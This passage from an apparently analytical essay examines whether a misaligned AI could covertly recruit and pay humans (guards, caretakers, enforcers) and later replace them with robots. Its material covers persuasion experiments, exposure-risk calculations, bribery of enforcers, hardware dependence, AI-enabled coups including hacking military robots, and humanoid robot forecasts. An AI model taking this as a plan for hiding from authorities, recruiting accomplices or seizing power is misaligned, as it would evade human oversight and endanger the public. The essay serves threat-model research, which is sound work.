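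The average gift was 6.6 pence higher after a chat with the fundraisers than after a chat about something unrelated, and 21.3 pence higher after a chat with the AI. Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either.

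The AI also beat champion debaters at changing people's political opinions, apparently because it made so many factual claims so quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI recruiter posing as a person would have to accept similar limits. It would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and few gangs have recruiters that persuasive.

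Persuasion works far less well when the AI has to hide it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot in ordinary life. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, these hidden arguments had moved support for one version of the policy by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

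The main difficulty was getting to the subject. Forty percent of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. On a broader scale of attitudes, covert persuasion had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If the whole effect came from the 60 percent whose conversations did mention basic income, it averaged about 0.057 among them, still about a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation.

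A job offer is more like the open conversation, because someone who answers an advertisement expects to hear about the job. The covert result applies more to an AI that tries to recruit allies gradually through everyday chats.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about dangerous or criminal work. The donors gave up part of a £1 windfall, and people who changed their minds about basic income gave up nothing. Someone who agrees to burn a warehouse risks prison, and usually has hours or days after the conversation to reconsider. Researchers could not ethically offer people real arson jobs to test this. The donation result does suggest that a persuasive conversation may not keep a guard loyal for months. An AI could talk to the guard every day, but the donation study tested only one conversation.

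Better persuasion could still reduce the number of people who hear an offer and refuse. If the AI approaches four people per hire and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing the operation, as before, the risk of exposure is 11 percent when hiring three caretakers and 94 percent when hiring 70 people. If it needed to approach only two people per hire, the risks would fall to 6 and 76 percent. This would help the smaller operation, but the larger one would still probably fail.

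### What an AI payer lacks

A human payer who works remotely can travel when trust matters, as Kejia Wang did when he went to China to meet people involved in the North Korean laptop scheme. An AI would have to send someone, and the workers might then become loyal to that person. The Russian state paid Wagner's fighters, but thousands of them followed Yevgeny Prigozhin when he rebelled against the country's generals.

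The AI would also lack a personal record of paying. Many copies of one AI model could make separate promises, and a worker couldn't tell whether the copy making an offer had cheated someone else. The copies might agree to honor every promise, but a worker couldn't confirm that either. A human using a false name has much the same problem, so the AI's disadvantage is smallest in the online market for petty crime and largest for a long job with a lot of money at stake.

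To punish a worker physically, an AI would have to hire somebody else. In the earlier model, a penalty of 43 was enough to keep a worker honest when each side weighted future jobs at only d = 0.3. But a worker facing that penalty would pay up to 43 to escape it. An enforcer hired on the same terms could expect only 17 from later jobs, so would do better to take the bribe. Enforcers who expected to work for the AI for longer would be harder to bribe, but also better placed to take over.

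The AI's dependence on hardware is harder to overcome. If police raid the building that holds the only copy of the AI, they can shut the payer down for good. Copies elsewhere reduce this danger, but they all need electricity and replacement chips, which people produce.

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Karnofsky used, has proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough robots, mines and factories to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. They also disagree about how many people would still be needed if robots did most of the work. Cotra suggests it could be thousands. Lee thinks it would be far more because the remaining jobs are scattered, and someone would have to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile that a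 part depends on.

A misaligned AI in hiding doesn't need to employ any of these people, because it can buy chips and electricity like any other customer. Its dependence on suppliers becomes dangerous to it once it is in open conflict with a government. The government could cut off its power and spare parts without entering the site, so guards would be little help.

### Needing people as a check on power

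The need for other people's help has also limited human rulers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this spreads power through society. People who might refuse an order are an obstacle to anyone planning to seize a country. Sufficiently advanced AI and robots could remove that obstacle by doing all of these jobs while being loyal to a single person.

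Forethought mainly considers human leaders, such as heads of state and AI company executives, and it assumes AI far more capable than today's. But the argument also applies to an AI acting for itself, because any person it needs can refuse, leave or tell others.

This check has never been completely reliable. Forethought notes that a few battalions have carried out successful coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Binder points out that rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their citizens. Those rulers still need soldiers and clerks, but they have the money to pay them, and they also have courts, prisons and a territory. Their example suggests that money can buy a good deal of cooperation for someone who already runs a state, but it gives much less reason to expect the same for a payer that has only money.

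Robots could weaken the check well before they replaced everyone. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in every 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. By the same arithmetic, a headquarters that would otherwise need 1,000 people could run with 50. At $80,000 a year each, payroll would fall from $80 million to $4 million. If each person carried a 1 percent chance of exposure, the overall risk would fall from near certainty to about 40 percent. But each of the 50 could demand more, since the site couldn't run without work only they could do.

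An AI might stop needing fighters at a different time from caretakers. In one route to a coup in Forethought's report, AI hacks into military robots and autonomous weapons that a state has already deployed. An AI that could do this would have no reason to hire soldiers, even if it still needed a person to replace a broken power supply.

### How soon robots could do the work

Capable robots were still scarce in late 2026. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. About 70 percent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centers, which leaves roughly 7,500 for ordinary work.

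Other counts differ. TechNode (2026) gives 19,100 for the same six months but says that more than 70 percent went to industrial and commercial uses. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at over 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The sources probably define "humanoid" and "commercial use" differently, but even the highest count is tiny compared with the human workforce.

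The robots already in use mostly repeat one task in one controlled area. Sellers describes a model called Digit that has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, which is a small volume for a large distribution center. A company pays about $500,000 to try Digit in its own operations, enough to employ three caretakers at $80,000 each for two years. Tesla has started building its Optimus robot on a production line but doesn't expect to sell it to other companies until around the end of 2027.

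The world also has a record 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). These are good at fast, precise, repetitive factory work but of little use for guarding a gate or finding a fault in a server room. The federation does not expect humanoids to become universal factory helpers in the near or medium term. The research firm Gartner, which Sellers also cites, expects fewer than 20 companies to use them in full production in factories and supply chains through 2028.

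Growth could change this fairly quickly. IDC expects annual humanoid shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, roughly what yearly doubling from 50,000 in 2026 would produce. If the doubling continued, manufacturers would have shipped a total of about 100 million humanoids by 2036. That would fit Cotra's ten-year forecast, provided the robots were useful.

Whether robots will be useful depends on what limits them now. Cotra thinks the larger problem is their control software, and Binder agrees, pointing out that machines under human remote control have done skilled work for decades. If so, better AI could quickly make many existing robots useful, and hired people could lose their importance to an AI payer almost as fast. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body, especially in its hands, energy use and durability. A robot that needs factory repairs every week because an elbow motor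 has worn out would be a poor replacement for a worker.

For a small operation, though, robots wouldn't need to be cheap or durable. Lee accepts that an AI needing only a thousand robots could use humanoids that broke down every week, if it constantly repaired or replaced them. An AI with one server building would need only a handful.
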